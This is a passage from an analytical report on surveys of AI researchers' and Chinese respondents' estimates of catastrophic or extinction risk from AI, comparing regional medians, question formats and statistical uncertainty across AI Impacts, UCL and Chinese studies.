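In the earlier example of ten imaginary respondents, changing two answers doubled the median. The same can happen in much larger groups, because people tend to answer probability questions with round numbers. Many say 5% or 10%, and few say 7%.

Here are two invented groups of 100 people:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 16 | 16 |
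| 5% | 15 | 13 |
| 10% | 16 | 18 |
| 20% | 17 | 17 |
| 50% | 16 | 16 |
| **At 5% or below** | **51** | **49** |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **13.9%** | **14.0%** |

The only difference is that two people in Group B answered 10% instead of 5%, which changes the two middle answers from 5% to 10%.

In the real survey, too, a difference of about four percentage points in the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% was enough to double the median. Among those who saw the general wording of the extinction question, 47% gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. Among those who saw the wording about loss of control, the figures were 51% and 10%.

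Opinion can also shift while the median stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years. So regions with the same 5% median in the table could differ by ten percentage points in the share giving at least a 10% chance, while the difference between the 10% and 5% medians on extinction could come from a much smaller gap in that share.

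### Is the extinction gap real?

Grace and colleagues do not give a margin of error or significance test for the regional medians, nor do they report regional means or group sizes. They also do not state which wordings of the extinction question the medians cover. The medians probably cover all three, since AI Impacts pools the three wordings for other calculations in its FAQ.

Pooling should not create a regional gap by itself, because random assignment gives each region almost the same mix of wordings.

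The published totals allow a rough test of whether chance could have produced the gap. Across the three wordings, about 46.7% of all respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. For the Asian median to be 10%, at least half of the Asian-educated respondents must have done so. If they made up 39% of the people who answered, as they did for the HLMI question, and exactly half of them gave at least 10%, the share among everyone else, x, follows from the total:

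0.39 × 50% + 0.61 × x = 46.7%

x ≈ 44.5%

The smallest gap that fits the published medians is therefore about 5.5 percentage points. With roughly 1,000 people in the Asian group and 1,600 in the other group, chance alone would produce a gap of this size less than 1% of the time. But if the medians include only people who were asked the general wording, the groups are half as large and the smallest possible gap is about 5 points, which chance would produce about 8% of the time.

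The evidence therefore suggests a real difference, though not necessarily a large one. If 60% of Asian-educated respondents and 38% of everyone else had answered 10% or more, the overall share would be the same, and the medians could be too. The true gap in that share could be 5 percentage points or more than 20.

The team has posted the anonymised answers on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. If the file includes the region where each person studied as an undergraduate, anyone could replace this estimate with a proper test, such as a permutation test. In that test, a computer shuffles the region labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. It would be more informative for the mean, or for the share of people who gave at least 10%, than for the median.

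With individual answers, analysts could also compare regions separately for each question wording. They could check whether Asian-educated respondents who gave high estimates for extinction also gave high estimates for an extremely bad outcome.

### Why the two questions give different pictures

Asian-educated researchers might be slightly more worried on both questions, even though the medians differ on only one. A group's median reaches 10% when half of its members give an estimate of at least 10%. About 47% of the whole sample did so on the extinction question, but only 38% did on the question about extremely bad outcomes. If this share were five points higher in the Asian-educated group than among everyone else on both questions, it would be 50% versus 45% on extinction, and the medians would be 10% and 5%. On extremely bad outcomes, it would be 41% versus 36%, and both medians would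 be 5%.

Differences in timelines may also contribute. Doubts about whether HLMI will arrive should affect only the answers to the extinction question. Someone who suspects that HLMI will never arrive, or will not arrive within the 100 years specified in one wording of that question, has a reason to give a lower number.

In an invented example, two researchers agree that HLMI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and that nothing less advanced could cause one. The first puts the chance that HLMI ever arrives at 95%, and the second puts it at 70%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe should therefore be 9.5% and 7%. If they round to the nearest multiple of five, they will write 10% and 5%, even though they agree about how dangerous HLMI would be.

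This would fit the medians, but it could not double people's estimates unless rounding widened the gap. To double an estimate, Asian-educated researchers would have to consider HLMI twice as likely to arrive as everyone else does. Everyone else already gave it even odds within about 28 years, so their probability of its arriving over a century or more is too high to double.

Timelines also cannot explain why the Asian median was higher for extinction than for an extremely bad outcome. The whole sample's means show the same pattern. Here too, some respondents may have had weaker AI in mind when they answered the extinction question. Others may have counted disempowerment, which that question includes, as less than "extremely bad". They would then probably have counted it as "bad", but Asia's median for that outcome was the lowest of the three regional groups.

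The higher Asian median for an extremely good outcome is compatible with a higher estimate of extinction, because a person can put more probability on both extremes by putting less on milder outcomes. Among all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Even among those who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The medians alone do not show whether Asian-educated researchers expect AI to have more dramatic effects or are more inclined to give large numbers to the ends of a scale.

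People who said they had thought a lot about the issue show a similar pattern. Their medians were higher than those of people who had thought little about it, both for extinction (9% against 5%) and for an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%). If more of the Asian-educated respondents had thought a lot about the issue, that could explain part of the regional difference. Grace and colleagues do not report how much respondents from each region had thought about it.

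The paper's figures on amount of thought also conflict with each other. In a second table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But the median for the same people is 5%, so at least half of them gave 5% or less. The 71% is probably the mistake. If it were correct, about 1,000 of the respondents who had thought either a lot or little would have given more than 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 remaining respondents could have done so, which is hard to believe.

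### How the survey team interprets the regional figures

Grace and colleagues write that region affected extinction estimates "somewhat". They put more emphasis on how similar the answers were across regions, question wordings and types of employer. They regard this similarity as robust evidence that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

The medians support this claim well if "nontrivial" means about 5%. In Asia, Europe and North America, the median was at least 5%, so at least half of the respondents in each group gave 5% or more. The difference between 10% and 5% may be uncertain, but nothing in the survey suggests that only researchers educated in the West are concerned about extinction.

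The regional figures also help answer a common criticism of the survey, that people who already worry about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts argues that its name and its links to the AI safety community should be better known to people who studied in the United States than in Europe or Asia. If that recognition had attracted worried respondents and inflated the results, the North American median should be the highest, but it is the same as Europe's and lower than Asia's. The argument requires only that the North American median not be the highest, so it holds even if Asia's is higher only by chance. It doesn't rule out other reasons why worried people might have been more likely to respond.

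Groups that are similar in this sense may not be equally worried, though. A group in which most people say exactly 5% is much less worried than one in which many say 30%, but both would pass this test.

Elsewhere in its FAQ, AI Impacts treats the difference as real. It reasons that because Asian-educated researchers were less likely to respond and gave higher extinction estimates, a more representative group of respondents would expect AI to be "sooner and more risky". It is probably right about the direction, but the effect on the overall extinction result would be small. Assuming the minimum gap calculated above, weighting Asian-educated respondents to correct for their lower response rate would raise the share of respondents who gave 10% or more from 46.7% to about 47%, and the median would remain 5%.

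### Regional figures from 2022 and later surveys

Neither the 2022 results page nor the later paper gives catastrophe estimates by region for 2022. For the whole sample, the medians for an extremely bad outcome and for the two extinction wordings used that year were the same as in 2023. AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2022 answers, so a regional comparison may be possible, but the groups would be small. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question. If 39% of them studied in Asia, as in 2023, the Asian group would have 58 people. The share of that group giving at least 10% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so chance could easily determine whether the group's median was 5% or 10%.

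The 559 answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes would be more useful. On the same assumption, about 220 of them would come from Asian-educated people, giving a margin of error of about seven points. A difference would also be easier to detect on this question in 2022 than in 2023, because 48% of the whole 2022 sample gave a probability of at least 10%, close to the 50% needed for the median to reach 10%. If Asian-educated researchers were even slightly more worried than the rest, their 2022 median might well have been 10%.

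AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of respondents had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much for the two figures to establish a trend. Neither figure is a catastrophe estimate, since a researcher could want slower progress because of misinformation or job losses and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

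## Surveys carried out in China

The conference surveys group researchers by where they studied, regardless of where they live now. Between 2021 and 2024, three other surveys recruited people in China. Their main results seem to conflict. In one survey, 68% of respondents said that advanced AI poses an existential risk, but in another, students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction.

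None of the three surveys included a question about the probability of a catastrophe, so none has a figure to compare with the 10% median for Asian-educated researchers in 2023. Most respondents were also not AI researchers.

### The 2021 strong AI survey

Yi Zeng and Kang Sun, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, asked Chinese participants whether strong AI is possible, desirable and dangerous. They define strong AI as AI that matches humans in every respect, or surpasses them in every respect. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founding director of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, where Sun is a research fellow. They collected the answers between May and July 2021 and published the results in 2023.

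The survey team posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on the messaging app WeChat, partly through their own contacts and group chats, and received 1,032 valid responses. About 14% of respondents were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI development, or roughly 300 people in AI combined. Another 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations. The respondents included 63 people with academic honours, such as fellowships of Chinese AI and computing societies, whom the team reached through those organisations. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

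| Percentage who agreed that | All respondents | People with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77 | 79 |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68 | 72 |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69 | 69 |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69 | 76 |

The higher figure for existential risk among the honoured group could easily be due to chance. It corresponds to 44 of 61 people, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Zeng and Sun also found that people in AI were less likely than those in other fields to say that strong AI poses an existential risk, so the survey gives little reason to think that expertise made respondents more worried.

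Many respondents must have considered strong AI both dangerous and worth building. If 68% said it poses an existential risk and 77% said it should be developed, at least 45% said both. Similarly, at least 37% said both that it poses an existential risk and that it can coexist harmoniously with humans. These answers are consistent if "poses a risk" means that a disaster is possible, but much harder to reconcile if it means that a disaster is likely.

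### Why a yes is not a probability

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both reasonably say that AI poses an existential risk. Another person who puts it at 1% might say no because they consider that chance too small to call a risk. The share of people who say yes therefore depends on how large a chance each person counts as a risk, as well as on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

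The share of respondents who say yes depends on how likely they think extinction must be to warrant a yes. Of the ten imaginary respondents from earlier, who answered 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent, 80% would say yes if any chance above zero were enough, 40% if the chance had to be at least 10%, and 10% if extinction had to be more likely than not. Their median estimate is 5% in all three cases.

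A group can be more likely to say yes while giving lower probabilities on average. If everyone in one group puts the chance at 1%, all of them might say yes. If half of another group puts it at 0% and half at 40%, only half would say yes, but the group's average estimate would be 20%.

The 68% result from China is compatible with estimates like those in the 2023 conference survey. At least 64% of the researchers in that survey gave some probability to an extremely bad outcome, and the median estimate was 5%. If they had answered a yes-or-no question and counted any chance above zero as a risk, their result would have been close to the one from China.

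The two question formats lead to very different headlines, though. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news stories about the conference survey all repeated some version of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. With a yes-or-no question, the same opinions could have led to a headline that about two-thirds of AI researchers see an extinction risk.

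When Zeng and Sun asked respondents what risks strong AI poses, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control it. Many wrote about unemployment and inequality. Some wrote about the destruction of humanity, but their answers don't show how likely they thought it was.

### Do people in China expect strong AI later?

Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad. This would contradict the conference surveys, in which Asian-educated researchers expected HLMI sooner than others did.

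The conclusion relies on a figure of 89%. Zeng and Sun asked respondents when they expected strong AI, then added up the shares who chose each date, including the latest option, "after 2120". The total was 89% for the whole sample and 88% for people working in AI.

This 89% total includes everyone who chose any date, so it gives almost no information about when people expect strong AI. It would be the same if they had all chosen 2030 or all chosen "after 2120". It mainly shows how many people presumably chose "never" (11%).

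Zeng and Sun compare the 89% with results from Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, who surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. Walsh asked each person for three dates, by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. These are the median answers:

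| Chance of reaching the milestone | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

Walsh's 2109 figure means that about half of the AI experts would have been 90% confident that strong AI would exist by that year. Zeng and Sun instead take it to mean that 90% of AI scholars expected strong AI by around then. The 90% in Walsh's question is a level of individual confidence, while the 89% in the Chinese survey is a share of people. Walsh's dates of 2109 and 2118 are also imprecise, because the last year on his list was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", and he doesn't explain how he turned "after 2100" into a year.

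The 89% is better compared with the share of experts elsewhere who thought that such AI would ever arrive. Walsh describes a 2016 survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni in which 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, said when they expected superintelligence. A quarter answered "never", compared with about 11% in China. Superintelligence is a harder milestone, so this doesn't show that people in China were more confident, but it doesn't suggest that they were less confident either.

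Walsh's 50% row is the closest match for dates, because a person asked for a single date will probably give one that seems about as likely to be too early as too late. The most popular answer in China was 2050, and the median for Walsh's AI experts was 2061. This is not good evidence that the Chinese respondents expected strong AI sooner, because the most popular answer can be far from the median. Zeng and Sun report no median, and the second most popular answer was "After 2120".

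Even a median would have been hard to interpret. Strong AI has to match humans at everything, while Walsh asked about machines that could do most professions, so forecasts for strong AI should be later. But about 70% of the Chinese sample worked outside AI, and the date by which Walsh's non-experts expected a 50% chance of such machines was 22 years earlier than his AI experts' date. These two differences would shift the median in opposite directions, and neither is related to nationality.

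Some respondents also chose a date for strong AI without having said that it could be achieved. Among respondents working in AI, a little over 76% said it could be achieved but 88% chose a date, a difference of roughly one in ten.

Zeng and Sun also asked the honoured group to choose the highest animal level that autonomous AI (AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment) could reach by 2030. About 21% chose the fruit fly and 16% the rat, while smaller numbers chose marmosets, zebrafish or a tiny worm. Three people, or 5%, chose humans, so few of these scholars expected human-level AI within nine years. Walsh's AI experts did not expect it that soon either, as their median date for a 10% chance of it was 2035.

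Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, misreport the 89% figure, writing that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's participants believed strong AI would appear only after 2120. That cannot be right, since 2050 was the most popular answer. The mistake is understandable, because Zeng and Sun's list of findings pairs "around 90%" with "after 2120" without explaining that the total includes everyone who chose an earlier date.

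### The April 2023 poll on pausing AI

On March 29, 2023, the American non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within a week, 566 people across most of China's provinces had answered an anonymous online questionnaire about it. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reports the results.

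| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Supported the pause proposed in the letter | 27.4% |
| Supported a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.7% |
| Did not support a pause | 30.6% |
| Did not believe that a pause would be effective | 29.5% |

About a third of the Chinese respondents supported some kind of pause. Corvino and Li contrast these results with two US polls. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of US adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 51% did.

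The answer options may explain part of the gap. Respondents in China who liked the idea of a pause but doubted that anyone would comply could choose the answer about effectiveness. Without that answer, total support could have been anywhere from 33%, if none of the people who chose it had backed a pause, to 63%, if all of them had. The American figures fall within that range.

The poll found much more agreement about rules, with 91% saying that every large AI model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Support was 93% among AI researchers who did not work on large models, but 81% among those who did.

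A pause would have interrupted the work of people working on large models, and 46% of them opposed it. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence describes this figure inconsistently, as the share of large-model practitioners who opposed a pause and as the share of opponents who worked on large models. The first description must be correct, because no whole number out of the 173 opponents gives the published 45.71%, but 32 out of 70 does. A total of 70 also fits the 81.43% who supported mandatory frameworks, which is 57 out of 70.

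The large-model group therefore probably had 70 people. With a group that small, the 81% figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so their support for mandatory frameworks may have been only slightly lower than other respondents'. Their greater opposition to a pause is less likely to be due to chance, since only about 28% of other respondents opposed one.

The questions about a pause and a mandatory framework don't measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Supporters of a pause mentioned threats to human existence, but also unemployment, misuse and a lack of openness. A mandatory framework could deal with any of these, and 83% of the people who opposed a pause wanted such a framework.

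In the whole sample, 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society. If everyone answered both questions, at least 108 of the 187 people who supported a pause also expected this, so supporting a pause did not necessarily mean being pessimistic about AI.

### The 2024 survey of elite students

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited participants through online forums that only current students can use, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each (about $0.40 to $2.80).

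These respondents were students, not AI researchers. The forums are open to students of any subject, and most respondents will never work in AI. The survey is useful mainly for its variety of questions, because the same people could look relaxed or worried depending on what Corvino and Li asked.

About 80% of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, while 7% disagreed. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with goals that conflict with human ones came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

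Other answers sound more worried. When the students ranked the risks of AI that concerned them most, existential risk came third, behind surveillance and misinformation but ahead of wealth inequality, political tension and bias. Counting only first choices, it came second. Its higher place on first choices suggests that opinion was divided, with one group putting existential risk at the top and many others putting it well down the list. Another 61% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. (The article's opening summary misprints these two figures as 7% and 31%.)

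The students were also asked about a six-month pause, this time without an option for people who thought it would be ineffective. About 35% supported a pause, close to the 33% in the 2023 poll, while 43% opposed it, up from 31%. This suggests that many people who chose that option in the 2023 poll would have opposed a pause if they'd had to choose a side. But the samples were different, and a year had passed since the letter.

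Students may also be a poor guide to researchers' timelines. Half of them thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely to think so. If technical knowledge makes students more sceptical, we would expect researchers to be even more sceptical, but Asian-educated researchers gave comparatively early dates in the conference surveys.

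### How the format changes the headline

The table shows results from China alongside the probability that Asian-educated researchers gave in the 2023 conference survey.

| Who answered | Question | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Chinese sample, 2021 | Does strong AI pose an existential risk? | Yes or no | 68% yes |
| Elite students, 2024 | Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | Rating | 17% agreed |
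| Elite students, 2024 | What is most likely to cause human extinction? | Ranking | AI last |
| Elite students, 2024 | Which risks of AI are most concerning? | Ranking | Existential risk third |
| Asian-educated researchers, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | Probability | Median 10% |

One person could hold views that fit nearly all of these results. Suppose a student puts the chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction at 12%, pandemics at 9%, climate change at 8%, natural disasters at 7% and AI at 6%. She would rank AI last but could still say that it poses an existential risk, and her 6% is above the 5% median among researchers who studied in North America or Europe. She might also disagree that AI threatens humanity, because she thinks it will probably turn out fine. When she ranks the risks of AI, she could put surveillance and misinformation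 first because they are already happening, and extinction third because it would be so much worse than the rest.

A ranking shows only the order of the options, so someone with a very low estimate can also look alarmed. Mei's friend Jun puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and from each of the other causes at 0.01%, so he ranks AI first, even though his estimate is a sixtieth of Mei's.

The two rankings also involve different comparisons. AI came last among causes of extinction, which only means that students thought it less likely to kill everyone than nuclear war and the other options. Among the risks of AI, extinction came third because students found it more concerning than problems such as inequality and bias. A newspaper could therefore use the same survey to report either that Chinese students hardly worry about extinction from AI or that they consider it one of the technology's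 most serious risks.

Corvino and Li's respondents ranked AI last, but so did Americans when Rethink Priorities asked them the question that Corvino and Li later reused. The ranking therefore isn't good evidence of a difference between countries either.

The survey's rating question better supports the claim that Chinese students worry less. In the YouGov poll, 44% of US adults said AI was "very likely" or "somewhat likely" to cause human extinction, while 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten humanity. But calling something likely differs from agreeing that it could happen, and students at two elite universities aren't comparable to a country's adult population. The American figures also depend on the question. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates than YouGov when it asked about extinction within a fixed number of years.

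The gap between 68% in 2021 and 17% in 2024 is too large to interpret as a change in Chinese opinion. The earlier question was about strong AI, while the later one was about AI in general, so students who doubted that AI would ever surpass humans had a reason to answer no. This difference can explain only part of the gap. Even if every student who saw a threat also believed that AI would become more intelligent than humans, only 35% of the students with that belief would have seen a threat, about half of the 2021 figure. The students could also give a neutral answer, which 19% did, and translation may have affected both results.

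### The lack of recent data on researchers in China

There seems to be no published survey from 2025 or 2026 on how likely AI researchers in China think a catastrophe is. The existing results are old for a subject that changes this quickly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival.

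A new survey could put the same extinction question to two groups of researchers who took their first degree in China: those who now work in China and those who work abroad. If the two groups gave similar answers, education or upbringing would be a more plausible explanation for the Asian median than the country where researchers work.

In 2023, the regional gap in the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance of extinction could have been as small as 5.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size between researchers in China and those abroad, such a survey would need about 1,300 people in each group. Zeng and Sun's whole sample included only about 300 people who worked in AI.

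## Evidence on Europe and other regions

In the 2016 conference survey, researchers educated in Europe gave timelines about halfway between those of researchers educated in Asia and North America. In the 2023 survey, their median estimate for extinction was 5%, the same as for researchers educated in North America. Three other sources cover Europe: a survey by University College London (UCL), a set of interviews, and a small poll of Greek researchers. The UCL survey has by far the largest sample, but it did not collect probability estimates, and its main findings do not compare countries.

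### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024. The team collected 43,325 articles posted since 2020 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. From the articles' 165,226 authors, the team picked 99,516 at random and invited them by email, without offering payment. About 5,300 people completed the survey, and the team analysed the 4,260 who had also agreed to a consent form, or 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

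This sample is more varied than those of the conference surveys because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team also asked where people work, not where they studied, so Lin, the imaginary researcher from Beijing who moved to California, would be counted under the United States. Of the 3,765 people who named a country, 29% worked in the European Union, 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Europe therefore supplied more respondents than the United States, even though the questionnaire was only in English.

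The question that came closest to asking about catastrophe was an open-ended one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The table shows the four most common worries, followed by five categories that could include a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
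|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers, about 126 people, put existential risk first. Karanam, who sorted most of the responses, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

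The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The team classed this as disempowerment, but the extinction question in the 2023 conference survey included permanent and severe disempowerment, so the answer could have counted towards it. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%. That probably overestimates the share of people who were most worried about a catastrophe, since some answers appear in two rows and others may concern lesser harms. The true share is probably between 3% and 12%.

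### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL figure of 3% is a share of people, like the yes-or-no results from China, whereas the 5% median in the 2023 conference survey is a probability.

Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and are certain that AI will spread misinformation. If they all worry more about misinformation, nobody will name extinction as their greatest worry, but the median estimate will be 5%. In another group of 100, three people put the chance of extinction at 90% and the rest put it at zero. If only those three do so, 3% of the group will name extinction as their greatest worry, but the median estimate will be zero.

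The UCL result does not contradict AI Impacts' result, because AI Impacts also says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

Experts with the same opinions can appear much more worried about catastrophe when a survey asks whether they are concerned about it than when it asks them to rank their concerns. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone whose greatest worry is misinformation could easily agree with that statement.

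A person's greatest worry also depends on what they expect AI to become. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team left undefined, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). A region where more people think AGI is inevitable might therefore have more people who worry most about extinction, even if researchers everywhere agreed about how dangerous AGI would be.

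### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that the question treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about how uncertain they are or how much they differ, and doesn't let them frame the risk in their own way.

Scientific American reported similar complaints from some of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify a timeframe, the AI's capabilities or how it would cause extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions. He pointed out that some of them require people to assume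 that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

AI Impacts agrees that the answers are rough guesses and not reliable forecasts, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, they disprove the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, stated or not, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guess. AI Impacts also points out that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

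The accuracy of the guesses matters less when comparing regions. If researchers educated in Asia give higher probabilities than those educated in Europe, that is a fact about their opinions even if both groups are badly wrong about AI. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is more serious here, since researchers in two regions could give different numbers because they have different events in mind. Open-ended answers could help detect this, but only if someone compared them by region.

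AI Impacts has also criticised the UCL survey's methods. It notes that the response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and that the UCL team does not appear to have reported any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias (the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't). It also complains that the team did not make clear how it chose people to survey, and that it had apparently dropped 20% of the completed forms. The 2026 paper largely answers these last two points by describing the random draw and the consent requirement. The low response rate remains a weakness, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

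### What the UCL survey reveals about countries

The 2026 paper contains one comparison between countries. The team wanted to compare researchers' answers with polls of the British public, so it checked whether UK-based researchers differed markedly on any major issue and found no substantial differences. The paper gives no figures for this check and does not state how large a difference counted as substantial.

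The team tested whether people's greatest worries varied with their gender, type of employer, optimism, belief in AGI and opinion of the public, but did not test whether they varied by country. The full report on the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists 13 main findings, none of which compares countries or groups them by income.

Even with a full breakdown, most places would have too few respondents to show much about existential risk. About 300 respondents worked in China. If they were as likely as everyone else to name existential risk, about ten would have done so, and chance alone could easily move the Chinese figure anywhere between 1% and 5%. A comparison between the roughly 1,500 respondents in Europe and the 900 or so in the United States would be more precise.

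Poorer countries have even fewer respondents. The sample includes 714 people from 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of them worked in China or India. The other 45 countries had about 290 respondents in total, an average of six each.

### Interviews about an intelligence explosion

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The intelligence explosion in the title is a scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until the process no longer needs people.

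Participants who knew Chinese AI research communities described widespread scepticism there. One of them, a professor from China, said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies focus on applications that make money. Other participants described similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and the UK, and contrasted it with attitudes in Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues call this international evidence speculative because they have so little of it.

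This evidence is also partly second-hand. The professor was describing other people's opinions and did not seem to share them, telling the interviewers that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means". Also, most Weibo users are not AI researchers.

The contrast with Silicon Valley may reflect a difference between companies and universities. All the participants who worked at leading AI companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject at a university risked being dismissed as a crackpot. The person quoted on Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset" was a PhD student in a neighbouring field. Most of the leading companies are in or near Silicon Valley, so a German academic who compares the two places is also comparing companies with universities.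 The list of participants gives their type of employer but not their country, so readers cannot separate the effect of region from that of employer.

A researcher who doubts an intelligence explosion could still give a high catastrophe estimate, because they might expect AI to improve gradually and still consider it very dangerous. The interviews also took place before AI took over so much of the leading companies' research work in 2026, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

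### A catastrophe estimate from Greece

The conference surveys don't give a catastrophe estimate for any single European country, but an older survey gives one for Greece. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for published researchers. Of the about 250 members on the association's mailing list, 26 replied.

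Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This definition is easier to meet than the one AI Impacts later used. Their question about five long-run outcomes was similar to the AI Impacts question, but they described the worst outcome as "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table compares the Greek answers with those of the most-cited AI authors, a group that included many Americans.

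| | Greek association | 100 most-cited AI authors | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who replied | 26 | 29 | 170 |
| Median year for a 10% chance of HLMI | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Median year for a 90% chance | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Mean probability of an extremely good outcome | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 6% | 8% | 18% |

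The 18% average for all four groups is a poor standard for judging the Greek researchers' lower estimate, because it includes 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose mean was 24%. Most of the Greek members and the most-cited authors did technical work in AI, and the two groups gave similar estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

With so few people, the difference between 6% and 8% means very little. If one of the 26 Greeks had answered 50% instead of 0%, their mean would have been about two percentage points higher. The two groups also gave the same year for a 50% chance of HLMI, so this survey provides no good evidence that Greek researchers differed from a more American group on timelines or catastrophe. The outcome percentages are means, so they are not comparable with the 5% European median from 2023, and the 2023 survey team has not published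 a European mean.

### Regions without data

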